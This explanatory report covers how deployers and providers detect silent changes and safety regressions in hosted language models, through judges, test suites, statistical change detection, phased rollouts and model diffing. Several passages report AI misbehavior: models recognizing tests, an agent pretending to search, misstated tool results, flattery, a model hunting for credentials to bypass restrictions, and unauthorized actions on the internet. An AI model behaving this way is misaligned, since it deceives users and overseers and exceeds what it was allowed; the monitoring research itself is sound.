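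Verdicts can also depend on how the tester phrases the instructions. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had four small, cheap models judge whether AI agents had followed a written safety policy. They then reworded the policy, and human annotators confirmed that the meaning had not changed. The rewording changed up to 9.1 percent of verdicts, on top of the share that changed when they repeated the same request. Between 18 and 43 percent of all changed verdicts concerned clear cases, not borderline ones. A much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no extra changes from rewording, so paying for a stronger grader may be worthwhile.

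The grader is a hosted model that its provider may update or retire. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, measured the effect of changing the model on a different task, grading how well a passage answers a search query. With one set of instructions, replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini turned 28 percent of judgments from right to wrong. (The paper describes this as a share of the older model's correct judgments, but its accuracy figures fit only a share of all judgments.) Exact agreement with human graders fell from 56 to 36 percent on one collection and from 60 to 39 percent on another. With instructions that divided the task into questions, agreement was slightly better after the same update.

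A service that changes its grader and its chatbot's model at the same time can't tell which one caused a difference in scores. It should pin the grader to a snapshot where possible. Whenever the grader's model or instructions change, the service should have it grade a few hundred replies that the psychologist has already labeled. Weng and colleagues propose a "Judge Card" that records the grader's snapshot, its reliability and the date of the last check. The service should also save the old chatbot's replies so that a new grader can score both versions of the chatbot by the same standard.

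### Objections to a fixed suite

Providers are most likely to train on test prompts from public suites, because they compete on the results and may collect the prompts along with other training text. A deployer can keep its own suite private. Every test still sends the prompts to the provider, but a provider has little reason to train on one small customer's conversations.

Models may also behave better when they recognize a test. In the OpenAI paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or tests. It classified at least 98.9 percent of the conversations from each group of traditional evaluations as tests. Many were recognizable by their format, such as an exam-style question.

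OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) proposes testing a new model by replaying real conversations. The researchers take recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this, remove identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. A grader then counts the bad replies, which gives a forecast that OpenAI can compare with real use after the release. The paper reports that GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 percent of the replayed conversations as tests, about the same as the 5.4 percent for real ones. Replaying recent conversations also makes it harder to train for the test, because the prompts are new each time.

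Williams and colleagues looked at kinds of misbehavior that became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release. Replay predicted the direction of the change correctly 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. But its forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming no change. The worst error was for using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test setup and the live product, which is another reason to test the exact system that users will get.

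Outsiders can do something similar with less accuracy. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64 percent of the time. In a companion post, OpenAI reports that 95 percent of the rates predicted from WildChat were within a factor of about 11 of the real ones. This is accurate enough to distinguish common problems from very rare ones, but not to notice that a failure rate has doubled. The counseling service has better material in its own past conversations, if visitors have consented and the service removes anything that could identify them.

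The hardest objection to regression suites is that nobody can say how much of a model's behavior they cover. Programmers can at least count the lines of code their tests have run. Bhardwaj proposes comparable counts for agents, such as the share of available tools the tests have used, but no list exists of everything a user might say. Chishti and colleagues call this an open problem. Deployers also cannot safely concentrate on the cases most likely to regress, because *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* found no signal that identifies them in general.

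Random sampling is the best available way to catch failures that nobody thought to test for. If a model fails in 1 percent of the service's real conversations, a random sample of 300 will include at least one failure 95 percent of the time. Someone still has to recognize the failure, and the sample will miss very rare harms. OpenAI does not expect replaying past conversations to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, so tests written for specific severe harms remain necessary. Past conversations also represent only people who have already used the service. If it opened to teenagers for the first time, it would have none of their conversations to sample, and the psychologist would have to write the test cases.

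## Can a downstream developer detect a change that nobody announced?

A regression suite is only useful if someone knows when to run it. The compatibility gate that Chishti and colleagues propose can hold back a new model until it passes, but after a silent update, the new model is already answering the counseling service's visitors before the service can test it. Abraham and Bucknall found that few providers flag safety-relevant changes in their release notes, so those may not help either.

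The service could run its suite every day. Suppose the suite produces 2,400 replies, and the model reads 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and writes 200 for each. At $3 per million tokens read and $12 per million written, a run costs about $13, or $4,700 a year if run daily. The psychologist would also have to read the flagged replies every day, which would cost more. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions a project that ran a standard benchmark on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because the runs cost $5 a day. A cheaper plan is to watch for any change at all and run the suite only after finding one.

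### Changed or worse?

Statisticians would treat this as a two-sample test. The tester collects replies to the same prompts at two times and calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed if both sets came from the same source. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) formalize the problem for hosted models in *Model Equality Testing*. P is the distribution of replies at the earlier date, Q is the distribution today, and the tester checks whether the replies give enough evidence to reject the hypothesis that P = Q.

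Rejecting the null hypothesis shows that the replies changed, but not whether they got worse. If a new version of the chatbot opened every reply with "Thank you for telling me", the distribution of replies would shift a lot, but visitors might be just as safe. Nearly all the replies could look the same as before even if the chatbot began to miss 2 percent of hints at self-harm instead of 1 percent.

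*RADE* (2026) makes a similar distinction with a simpler measure, the share of requests for which two versions choose different outcomes, such as answering, abstaining or passing the case to a person. It treats those requests as cases to inspect, since the new outcomes may be better. The measure misses changes within an outcome. For example, if an updated chatbot starts replying to a hint at self-harm with breathing exercises, the measure misses the change if the old version also answered, because both replies count as answering.

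### One token an hour

Before a language model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, called log probabilities, along with the text. Developers can use them to detect changes that are hard to see in the text. If the probability of "Hello" falls from 60 to 55 percent, most replies will still begin with "Hello", but its log probability will fall from −0.51 to −0.60.

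Batching and differences in hardware make these values fluctuate even between identical requests, so a tester can't treat every difference as a change. Log probability tracking, which Chauvin and colleagues presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026, averages out the noise:

1. Send the single letter "x" and request one token of output.
2. Record the log probabilities that the API returns, usually for the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens. If a token is missing from one response, use the lowest value in that response.
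3. Repeat the request, then average each token's values separately for the earlier and later periods.
4. Find the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences.
5. Shuffle the responses between the two periods many times and repeat the calculation. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the real one.

The fourth step is the formula

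S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

where n is the number of tokens, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the earlier and later averages for token i. Suppose three tokens averaged −0.5, −1.2 and −3.0 last week and average −0.7, −1.0 and −3.1 today. The differences are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, so S is about 0.17. The shuffles show whether 0.17 is unusual for this model.

Most ways of modifying a model affect nearly all its weights, so the effects usually appear even on prompts unrelated to counseling, such as the letter "x". To measure the method's sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues altered five small models in 290 ways, by training them further, adding random noise to their weights or deleting some of the weights. They scored each method by how often it rated an altered model as more different than an unaltered one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method would score 1. Log probability tracking scored 0.915, a test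 based on 100 algebra questions scored 0.878, and Gao and colleagues' test scored 0.670. Tracking could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one example conversation. All the methods had more trouble detecting LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that changes the model much less.

One request an hour costs about 14 cents a year at the GPT-4.1 prices used above. Hourly sampling with the other two methods would cost $332 a year for the algebra questions and $146 a year for Gao and colleagues' test.

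### What the tracker found on live services

A tester who checks every hour needs a strict alarm rule. Hourly tests at the usual 5 percent significance level would produce about 438 false alarms a year on a model that never changed. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this kind of monitoring as change-point detection, which has to balance false alarms against delay. Chauvin and colleagues compared each set of 24 hourly responses with the 24 before it. They reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and exceeded its recent average by at least 12 standard deviations.

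They applied this rule to 189 endpoints, each a particular model on a particular host, over more than four months in 2025. It flagged 37 changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three involved models with published weights, which users might expect to be the most stable. The researchers had no record of actual changes to check the results against, and none of the providers they asked confirmed one. xAI and Fireworks did not answer. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

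The tracker flagged nothing on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, but that rules out only large, sudden shifts, because a slow change might never make one day look very different from the day before. Facchini found a difference in a GPT-4.1 snapshot by comparing results a year apart. A service should also compare today's responses with a set saved when it last tested the model's safety.

Many APIs don't return log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues got them from 23 percent of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that in March 2025 OpenAI and DeepSeek returned up to 20 log probabilities per token and Anthropic returned none. Providers can also make the method more expensive, as OpenAI did in September 2025 when it began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models called through OpenRouter.

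### Testing with text alone

Gao and colleagues' test needs only the model's replies. It measures the similarity of two replies to the same prompt with a kernel, a function that here counts the positions where both have the same token or character. The test statistic is the average similarity among the old replies, plus the average among the new ones, minus twice the average between old and new.

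Suppose two old replies match at 12 positions on average, two new replies at 14, and an old and a new reply at 10. The statistic is 12 + 14 − (2 × 10) = 6. If nothing had changed, all three averages would be about the same and the statistic would be close to zero. Repeatedly shuffling the replies between the old and new groups shows how often chance would give a value as high as 6.

With ten replies to each of 25 prompts, the test detected a typical alteration 77.4 percent of the time. The alterations were quantization, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision to save money, and watermarking, which biases the choice of words so that software can recognize the text later. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues compared 31 endpoints at nine companies with the Llama weights that Meta had published. Eleven endpoints gave a different distribution of replies from Meta's weights, and each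 audit cost less than a dollar. The replies from Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's version about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Every Together AI endpoint passed. Liang co-founded that company, but the paper states that no provider saw the results before publication.

Other researchers got weaker results. Cai and colleagues found that the test detected 8-bit quantization of smaller models less than 20 percent of the time. It also became less powerful when only some replies came from the altered model, as could happen innocently during a gradual rollout. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports a false alarm in which the kernel test flagged one host every time because the host left out the space at the start of each reply. With the space restored, the detection rate fell to 21 percent.

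Zhu and colleagues' own test avoids this problem but needs a local copy of the model. The tester sends 100 ordinary prompts to the host once each and generates 100 local replies to each prompt. The local model scores how unexpected the words in every reply are, and the tester ranks the host's reply to each prompt among the local ones. These ranks should be spread evenly from lowest to highest if the models are the same, so the models differ if the host's replies are too often among the most surprising. The test was good at detecting hidden system prompts that told a model to ignore its safeguards, but it couldn't reliably detect 8-bit quantization. *DiFR* (2025) describes a more direct comparison, in which the local copy uses the same random seed as the host. A service that rents a closed model can't use either approach.

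Developers of agents may care more about actions than wording. *AgentProv* (2026) applies a kernel test to the tools an agent chooses, so rephrased replies don't count as a change.

### Prompts on which the model is undecided

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that needs only the model's text output and is nearly as sensitive as methods that use log probabilities. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely next token.

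A small calculation shows why ties help. A model gives each token a raw score, and the sampling temperature determines how strongly the model favors the highest. If two tokens are far ahead of the rest and their scores differ by d, the leader's probability at temperature T is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

Suppose two tokens are tied at 50 percent probability each, and an update raises one token's score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability becomes 50.25 percent, and a tester would need a huge number of replies to notice the change. At a temperature of 0.001, it becomes 99.995 percent. If the scores had instead differed by 1 before the update, the model at this lower temperature would have chosen the same token before and after, and the tester would have seen no change.

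Exact ties between the two most likely next tokens should almost never occur, but rounding and server noise make near-ties behave like exact ones. The tester finds near-ties by sending many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that produce more than one answer. The tester then records 50 replies to each of five such prompts as a reference, and collects three new replies per prompt at each later check. Three replies to one prompt are weak evidence, because an unchanged tie gives three identical answers a quarter of the time, so the tester averages the shift from the reference over all five prompts.

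In experiments on small models, this method scored 0.9 on the same scale as before, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The best earlier text-only method scored 0.61 at the same cost. The researchers also checked 53 live endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, a redirect on January 29, 2026 from a Mistral model to a different, larger one. The earlier tracker had no evidence this strong for any of its 37 alarms.

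The live tests covered only inexpensive models. In a wider search of 131 endpoints, the researchers found border inputs on 78 percent. They couldn't apply the method to two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because they couldn't see the first token the model wrote.

| Method | Access needed | Requests per check | Smallest change detected in experiments | False alarms | How a provider could evade it |
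|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | Log probabilities | 10 in experiments, 24 live | One step of fine-tuning | Depend on the alarm rule; live rate unknown | Store old answers to the short prompt |
| Border inputs | Text, including the first token | 15 | One step of fine-tuning | Depend on the alarm rule; live rate unknown | Recognize the odd, repeated prompts |
| Model Equality Testing | Text | About 250 | One round of fine-tuning on 1,000 examples | Tester sets the rate, but trivial formatting can trigger it | Recognize repeated prompts, or mix old and new models |
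| Rank test | Text and a local copy of the model | 100 | 4-bit quantization in some models | Tester sets the rate | Harder, since each prompt looks ordinary and appears once |

Evasion matters more to a regulator than to the counseling service, because the service's provider is more likely to change a model for routine reasons than to disguise the change. An auditor who suspects deception can divide the prompts into a public set and a secret set that changes over time, as *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) proposes. If only the secret prompts show a shift, the provider has probably prepared for the public ones.

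### What an alarm leaves open

None of these methods identifies the cause of a change. New weights, quantization, a rewritten system prompt, different routing and new chips can all change a model's replies. One of the 37 alarms came from an endpoint where the returned tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues suspected a superficial change in how the host converted text to tokens. If a model runs on several hosts and changes on only one, that host is the likely cause. A deployer using a closed model on a single service can do little except ask the provider what changed.

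The size of a change is also a poor guide to its importance. Gao and colleagues found that the distance between two endpoints accounted for only 39 percent of the variation in the difference between their scores on a programming benchmark.

The purpose of a change also does not show whether it affects safety. In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 on several groups of ordinary language tasks, and its replies became more toxic. The most toxic version was trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences. Its replies were more toxic than those of a version deliberately trained to refuse less.

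A monitor can also raise no alarm when something has changed. If the provider tightens a classifier that acts only on messages about self-harm, or starts routing only emotional conversations to another model, the prompt "x" will get the same response as before. Methods that look at the first token can also miss a change that only makes replies shorter. The service could catch more of these changes by using its own test conversations in Gao and colleagues' test, which accepts any prompts, but each check would cost more. It should also run the full safety suite on a fixed schedule, whether or not there has been an alarm.

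### An alarm, then a safety test

Suppose the counseling service's model returns log probabilities. When the psychologist last approved the chatbot, the service saved eight replies to each of 300 conversations that hint at self-harm, and as many replies to ordinary complaints. It also saved a day of responses to the prompt "x", which a program has sent every hour since then.

The provider changes something on a Tuesday afternoon. By Wednesday afternoon the latest 24 responses all come from the changed system, and S is far above its usual range. The developers check that their own code and settings haven't changed, repeat the request from a second account and look for a notice in the provider's changelog. They find no explanation, so they run the safety suite, which costs about $26 for the two groups of conversations.

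Before the change, the chatbot failed in 24 of the 2,400 replies to hints at self-harm (1 percent). After the change, it failed in 51 (2.1 percent). If the failure rate had not changed, chance would produce a gap that large only about twice in a thousand comparisons. The new rate exceeds the 1 percent limit in the service's contract, even though failures on ordinary complaints fell from 120 to 72. If both failure rates had stayed within their limits, the service would have saved the new responses as its baseline.

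The developers can make this comparison only because the service saved the old replies.

Richter and colleagues' test could make the second stage cheaper. It needs a scorer that rates each reply from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity, and works like a series of bets. The tester starts with an imaginary stake of 1. For each prompt, a small neural network, trained on the earlier scores, assigns a value to the old reply's score and another to the new one's. The stake is then multiplied by

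(1 + old value − new value) / e^ε

where ε is the amount of change the tester is willing to tolerate. With ε at zero and values of 0.2 and −0.1, the stake grows by 30 percent. Twelve such results in a row would take it past 20, the level at which the tester declares a change. If behavior has stayed within the tolerance, the stake has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20, however often the tester looks.

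The researchers removed the safety training from three models in stages and compared each altered version with the original. For Llama 3, the test detected the least altered versions almost 80 percent of the time within 2,000 replies, and it detected larger changes within a few hundred replies. It detects improvements as well as harm, so the developers would have to check which way the scores had moved. Richter and colleagues warn that it isn't designed to find very isolated changes, such as a backdoor that only one phrase activates.

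### What a Debian user can verify

The owner of a Debian machine can verify, without statistical tests, that a package is the one Debian published. Debian publishes a hash for every package and signs the list of hashes with a secret key. Before installing a package, apt checks the signature and recomputes the hash, which won't match if anyone has altered even one character. Once installed, the program stays the same until someone changes it on that machine.

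A signature shows who published a package but not whether it matches the source code. To find out, someone has to rebuild the package and compare the files bit for bit. Ristea and Mavroudis explain that this works only if the build is reproducible, because otherwise a different compiler or build environment can change the result. Neither check shows that the source is safe, as the xz backdoor demonstrated.

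A developer who calls a hosted model receives only text and has no model file to check. The closest substitute OpenAI has offered is "system_fingerprint", a code returned with each response that is supposed to identify the configuration that produced it. Between March and May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes for six model names, using the same prompt, settings and account throughout. The pinned snapshot "gpt-4.1-2025-04-14" returned 163 different codes, and the most common appeared in only 8.4 percent of responses. A developer who set an alert for each new code would have received alerts constantly. OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated and doesn't include it in its newer API.

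Providers could offer something closer to a package signature through attestation. They would run the model in a protected part of the hardware, which would sign each reply together with a hash of the weights and configuration. An auditor could then confirm, without seeing the weights, that a given reply came from the tested system. This would require new infrastructure and the provider's cooperation, and it would not protect against a provider that controlled the whole attestation system. Cryptographic proofs could reduce the need for trust, but Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues cite a method that takes several minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

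The fingerprint results suggest that a single hash of the entire serving stack might change with every routine server adjustment and be no more useful than OpenAI's codes. Separate hashes for the weights, system prompt and classifiers would let the counseling service ignore a new server setting and run its safety suite when a classifier changed.

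## Does releasing to a few users first catch harmful behavior?

Unlike the counseling service, which has to guess when its model has changed, the provider knows. It can also give an update to a tenth of its users before the rest, as Ubuntu does. This works for software because a faulty package usually crashes on many machines within hours, the machines send crash reports automatically, and nobody would mistake a crash for an improvement. Harmful behavior in a model rarely has all of these properties.

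| Fault | Frequent? | Quick to show? | Reported automatically? | Plainly bad to the user? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | Usually | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flattery | Often | No | No | No, many users like it |
| Bad medical advice | Rarely | No | No | Only if the user knows better |
| Needless refusal | Often | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Unauthorized action by an agent | Rarely | Sometimes | Partly | Yes, if the user notices |

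Needless refusals are the harmful behavior most like a crash, because the user sees them at once and the provider can count refusals without asking anyone. The count also includes justified refusals, but a sudden jump among the first users to get the update is a good reason to pause the release and investigate.

An agent's actions leave a log, but someone still has to judge whether the user had allowed them. Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Claude Mythos Preview, which it released to selected organizations in April 2026, and of earlier versions of the model. It found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 outputs. For example, when the model lacked a password or key for a service, it sometimes searched for one it could use.

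Most people who ask for medical advice can't tell good advice from bad. Someone who takes a wrong dose may fall ill a week later and never connect the illness to the dose.

Flattery is common enough to measure, but user ratings of it are misleading. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for exchanges that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. According to Anthropic's summary, *Disempowerment patterns in real world AI usage*, severe cases occurred in about one in every 1,000 to 10,000 conversations, and the rate varied with the subject. At that rate, a first group with a million conversations a day would have at least a hundred severe cases a day. But users tended to rate these exchanges favorably at the time, and poorly only when they seemed to have acted on them. Ratings from the first two days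 of a rollout would therefore be misleadingly favorable, as they were in OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o.

### How long a doubled harm stays hidden

Suppose a harm occurs once in 100,000 conversations, an update doubles that rate, and the first group has a million conversations a day. The group would have about 10 cases a day with the old model and 20 with the new one. Actual counts vary by chance. If the cases are independent, they follow the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of seeing exactly k cases when the expected number is λ:

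P(k) = λᵏ × e^(−λ) / k!

Adding up these probabilities for λ = 10 shows that chance alone produces 16 or more cases on only 4.9 percent of days, so the provider could set its alarm at 16. For λ = 20, the count reaches 16 on 84 percent of days, so one day is usually enough to detect the doubling, provided that someone recognizes every case.

If users and staff recognize only one case in twenty, the expected counts fall to 0.5 and 1 a day, and it takes 20 days to accumulate the same 10 and 20. A provider that stopped to check after two weeks would have a 64 percent chance of noticing.

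Ubuntu's rollout takes 54 hours. If a tenth of the provider's users have a million conversations a day, all its users have 10 million. On Ubuntu's schedule, users would have 11.25 million conversations with the new model before it reached everyone.

| Rollout and share of cases recognized | Conversations with the update | Expected cases recognized, old and new rate | Alarm level | Chance of an alarm |
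|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed group, 1 day, all | 1 million | 10 and 20 | 16 | 84% |
| Fixed group, 14 days, 1 in 20 | 14 million | 7 and 14 | 13 | 64% |
| Fixed group, 20 days, 1 in 20 | 20 million | 10 and 20 | 16 | 84% |
| Ubuntu's schedule, first 18 hours, all | 1.5 million | 15 and 30 | 23 | 92% |
| Ubuntu's schedule, all 54 hours, 1 in 20 | 11.25 million | 5.6 and 11.3 | 11 | 57% |

If the provider recognized every case of harmful behavior, it would probably stop the update before more than 30 percent of users had it. If it recognized one case in twenty, it would have only slightly better than an even chance of noticing the problem by the time everyone had the update.

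These figures are optimistic because they assume that the provider knows the old rate exactly. Williams and colleagues found in OpenAI's data that the rate of a typical misbehavior varied more during the life of one model than it changed between that model and the next. Some of that variation may come from edits to the system prompt. It is safer to compare the first group with an equally large group still using the old model on the same days, but this roughly doubles the wait, to almost two days if every case is recognized and more than five weeks if only one in twenty is.

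Releasing to a smaller group first doesn't by itself reduce the number of people harmed before the provider detects the problem. If the provider recognizes one case in twenty, detection takes about 20 million conversations, however they are spread across users. That would take two days if everyone got the update and 20 days if a tenth of users did, and the update would cause about 200 extra cases either way.

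Releasing to a smaller group limits the harm done during delays. If people recognize a bad answer only a week later, a full release causes about 700 extra cases in that week, and a release to a tenth of users causes about 70. In both situations, recognizing more cases also helps. Raising the share recognized from one in twenty to one in two would cut the 200 extra cases to 20.

The counseling service could run its own phased release by sending a tenth of its visitors to a new snapshot. But if 5,000 visitors a year hint at self-harm, only about 500 would reach the new model. Detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1 to 2 percent requires about 2,300 replies from each version, which would take more than four years to collect. The service could still catch an obvious fault this way, such as a missing alert to staff, but it would have to rely on its test suite to catch subtler ones.

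### What to watch instead of ratings

A provider can raise the share of cases it recognizes by running a classifier on the first group's conversations, but when the harm is rare, false alarms can obscure a change in its frequency. Suppose the classifier catches every real case but also flags 1 in 10,000 harmless conversations. It would flag about 110 conversations a day with the old model and 120 with the new one, and the provider would need about a week to distinguish the two rates. If people read the flagged conversations and discard the false alarms, the wait drops back to about a day. A small team can read 120 conversations in a day.

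Providers can also choose more carefully which conversations to read. OpenAI's *Alignment Research Blog* describes LASER, which combines simple classifiers with slower reasoning models to pick out the conversations most worth evaluating. *CARE* (2026) describes a customer-service agent whose operators monitor part of its live traffic around the clock and pass on only confirmed failures. A new version must complete a fixed set of simulated cases, and the operators inspect those conversations for failures before comparing it with the current version on live traffic.

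Replaying past conversations on a new model lets the provider forecast its behavior before anyone is exposed to it. Williams and colleagues' forecasts for GPT-5.4 had uneven results. The table gives cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
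| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

Replay predicted the tripling of false claims about tools almost exactly. But it predicted a slight fall in replies that encourage emotional reliance, and these became two and a half times as common, which is the more worrying change for a counseling service.

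A wrong forecast is still useful during a rollout because the provider can check results against it. If the first group received a million replies a day and a grader checked them all, it would find about 320 cases of encouraged reliance instead of the forecast 106, and the provider could notice the difference on the first day. By releasing to a small group first, a provider can therefore catch a fairly rare harm quickly, if it has a working grader for that harm and doesn't wait for complaints.

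Standard test sets can completely miss changes in how often a model produces harmful content. OpenAI found no extremist content when it tested four GPT-5 models on its set of difficult prompts. But in real use, the rate rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.1, fell to 0.8 and then rose to 4.6.

The provider needs more conversations to detect harms that have no grader. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 for new kinds of misbehavior and found none. They assumed they would notice any behavior that appeared at least ten times. On that assumption, they had a good chance of finding behavior that occurs in at least about 3 of every 100,000 replies. The sample covered two weeks of use and began a week after the release, so even OpenAI's own check took far longer than Ubuntu's entire rollout.

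Agents' sessions are harder to replay because the files and websites they used have since changed, and an untested model could do real damage if it used the live ones. Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A separate model tried to tell the real sessions from the simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6 percent of the time when the simulator lacked these aids and 49.5 percent when it had them, which is close to chance. When OpenAI replayed its employees' coding sessions this way before releasing GPT-5.5, the new model misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

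### Comparing two models without a list of faults

Classifiers and graders check for faults that somebody has already described. Model diffing instead compares two models' replies to the same prompts to find any consistent difference.

In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a preview from September 2025, using 1,000 real prompts from the WildChat collection. For each prompt, a language model described how the two versions' replies differed. The researchers grouped similar descriptions, had a model summarize each group in a sentence, and checked the sentences against 500 new prompts. The preview put tables in 13.9 percent of its replies, up from 0.7 percent, and used more mathematical notation. Google had documented neither change. Both are harmless to most people, but the tables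 could break a product that displays plain text.

Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes a more active version, in which an agent writes its own prompts, compares the models' replies and tests its guesses. The agent is told to assume that the models are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise. It found that Gemini 2.5 Pro refused requests for weapon-making instructions and often added a suicide helpline, although nobody had mentioned self-harm. Gemini 3 Pro gave the helpline only when the user brought up self-harm. The agent also found that Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite sometimes complied with unsafe requests that the previous Flash Lite model had always refused.

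The counseling service's psychologist would want to know about both changes and might not have thought to test for either. But a language model writes each description from a limited number of replies, so someone has to confirm it with a larger test. In Google DeepMind's trials, the agent occasionally reported differences between two copies of the same model.

Both methods also missed a deliberately planted fault. Kempf and colleagues compared the model Gemma with a version trained to assume that its user is a woman. The methods found shorter answers and other side effects of the training, but not the assumption itself. When the researchers checked their prompts afterward, they found that few could have brought out the assumption, and that the model rarely showed it even in response to those. Comparing models this way finds only the differences that the prompts elicit, unlike a diff of two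 programs, which lists every changed line.

### Selected first groups

A provider can choose people who are likely to notice faults for the first group, instead of choosing at random. Ubuntu's developers considered this when they designed phasing. A note in Launchpad's *Phased updates of software packages* suggests updating reliable bug reporters first, to get better reports. OpenAI's volunteer testers and the developers who try Google's previews choose themselves, and most of them expect some problems. They may well recognize more faults than the average user, but few are likely to be in a crisis while they test.

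Employees are usually the earliest group. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to a small testing group for 24 hours before letting staff use it in coding tools. Anthropic's teams ran about a dozen checks in parallel, including a replay of a week of internal coding prompts, and recommended going ahead. The most concerning behavior emerged only when more employees used the model under monitoring. Anthropic said the 24-hour test missed it because automated tests could not easily imitate very long sessions, many of the worst behaviors were rare, and a small group could not try as many different settings as the whole company.

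In this case, the wider internal release exposed the behavior before the model reached outside organizations. Similarly, after several incidents, OpenAI paused internal use of an agent built for long tasks. It turned the incidents into new tests and began to monitor whole sequences of actions, because a series of permitted steps can still lead to a forbidden result.

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organizations access to Mythos Preview through a program called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* says the aim was to give the defenders of important software a head start, because the model was unusually good at finding security flaws. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, supported the restriction. The restriction protects people because Anthropic selects who gets the model, whereas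 a random first group, even a small one, could include an attacker.

Releasing to a few users first is a limited test of the model's own behavior. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in software, but it gives no count of faults in the model. It also says that the first group had few members from power, water, healthcare or communications. Anthropic added about 150 organizations in June, including more from those industries. An earlier pilot with outside partners led to no reports of serious incidents, but Anthropic's internal monitoring had found clearly dishonest behavior by earlier versions in fewer than 1 in 500,000 outputs. A pilot would need at least 1.5 million outputs to have a 95 percent chance of including one such case, and someone would still have to notice it.

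Security engineers working on code can reveal whether an agent exceeds its permissions on a large project, but not how it answers a frightened teenager. In June, according to its safety report, Anthropic released the next model as Fable 5, for general use with extra safeguards, and Mythos 5, for trusted partners without some of those safeguards. Two months later the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access and turned off its cyber safeguards. Anthropic later acknowledged that its audits before release had found no sign of misalignment this severe, and added tests for it.

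### The fast path at CrowdStrike

A phased release protects users only from changes that go through it. CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that watches customers' computers for attacks. The company's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two routes for updates. CrowdStrike ran automated and manual tests on each new version of the sensor, then released it to its own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Content files, which CrowdStrike stressed were "not code", told the sensor what suspicious behavior to look for. These files went through an automatic validator and then straight to customers.

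At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a content file with faulty data, which its validator had approved because of a bug. When the sensor read the file, it tried to access memory outside the permitted range, and Windows crashed. The company had relied partly on a stress test from March and on four earlier files of the same type that had caused no trouble. Customers who had chosen an older version of the sensor still got the file if that version was 7.11 or later.

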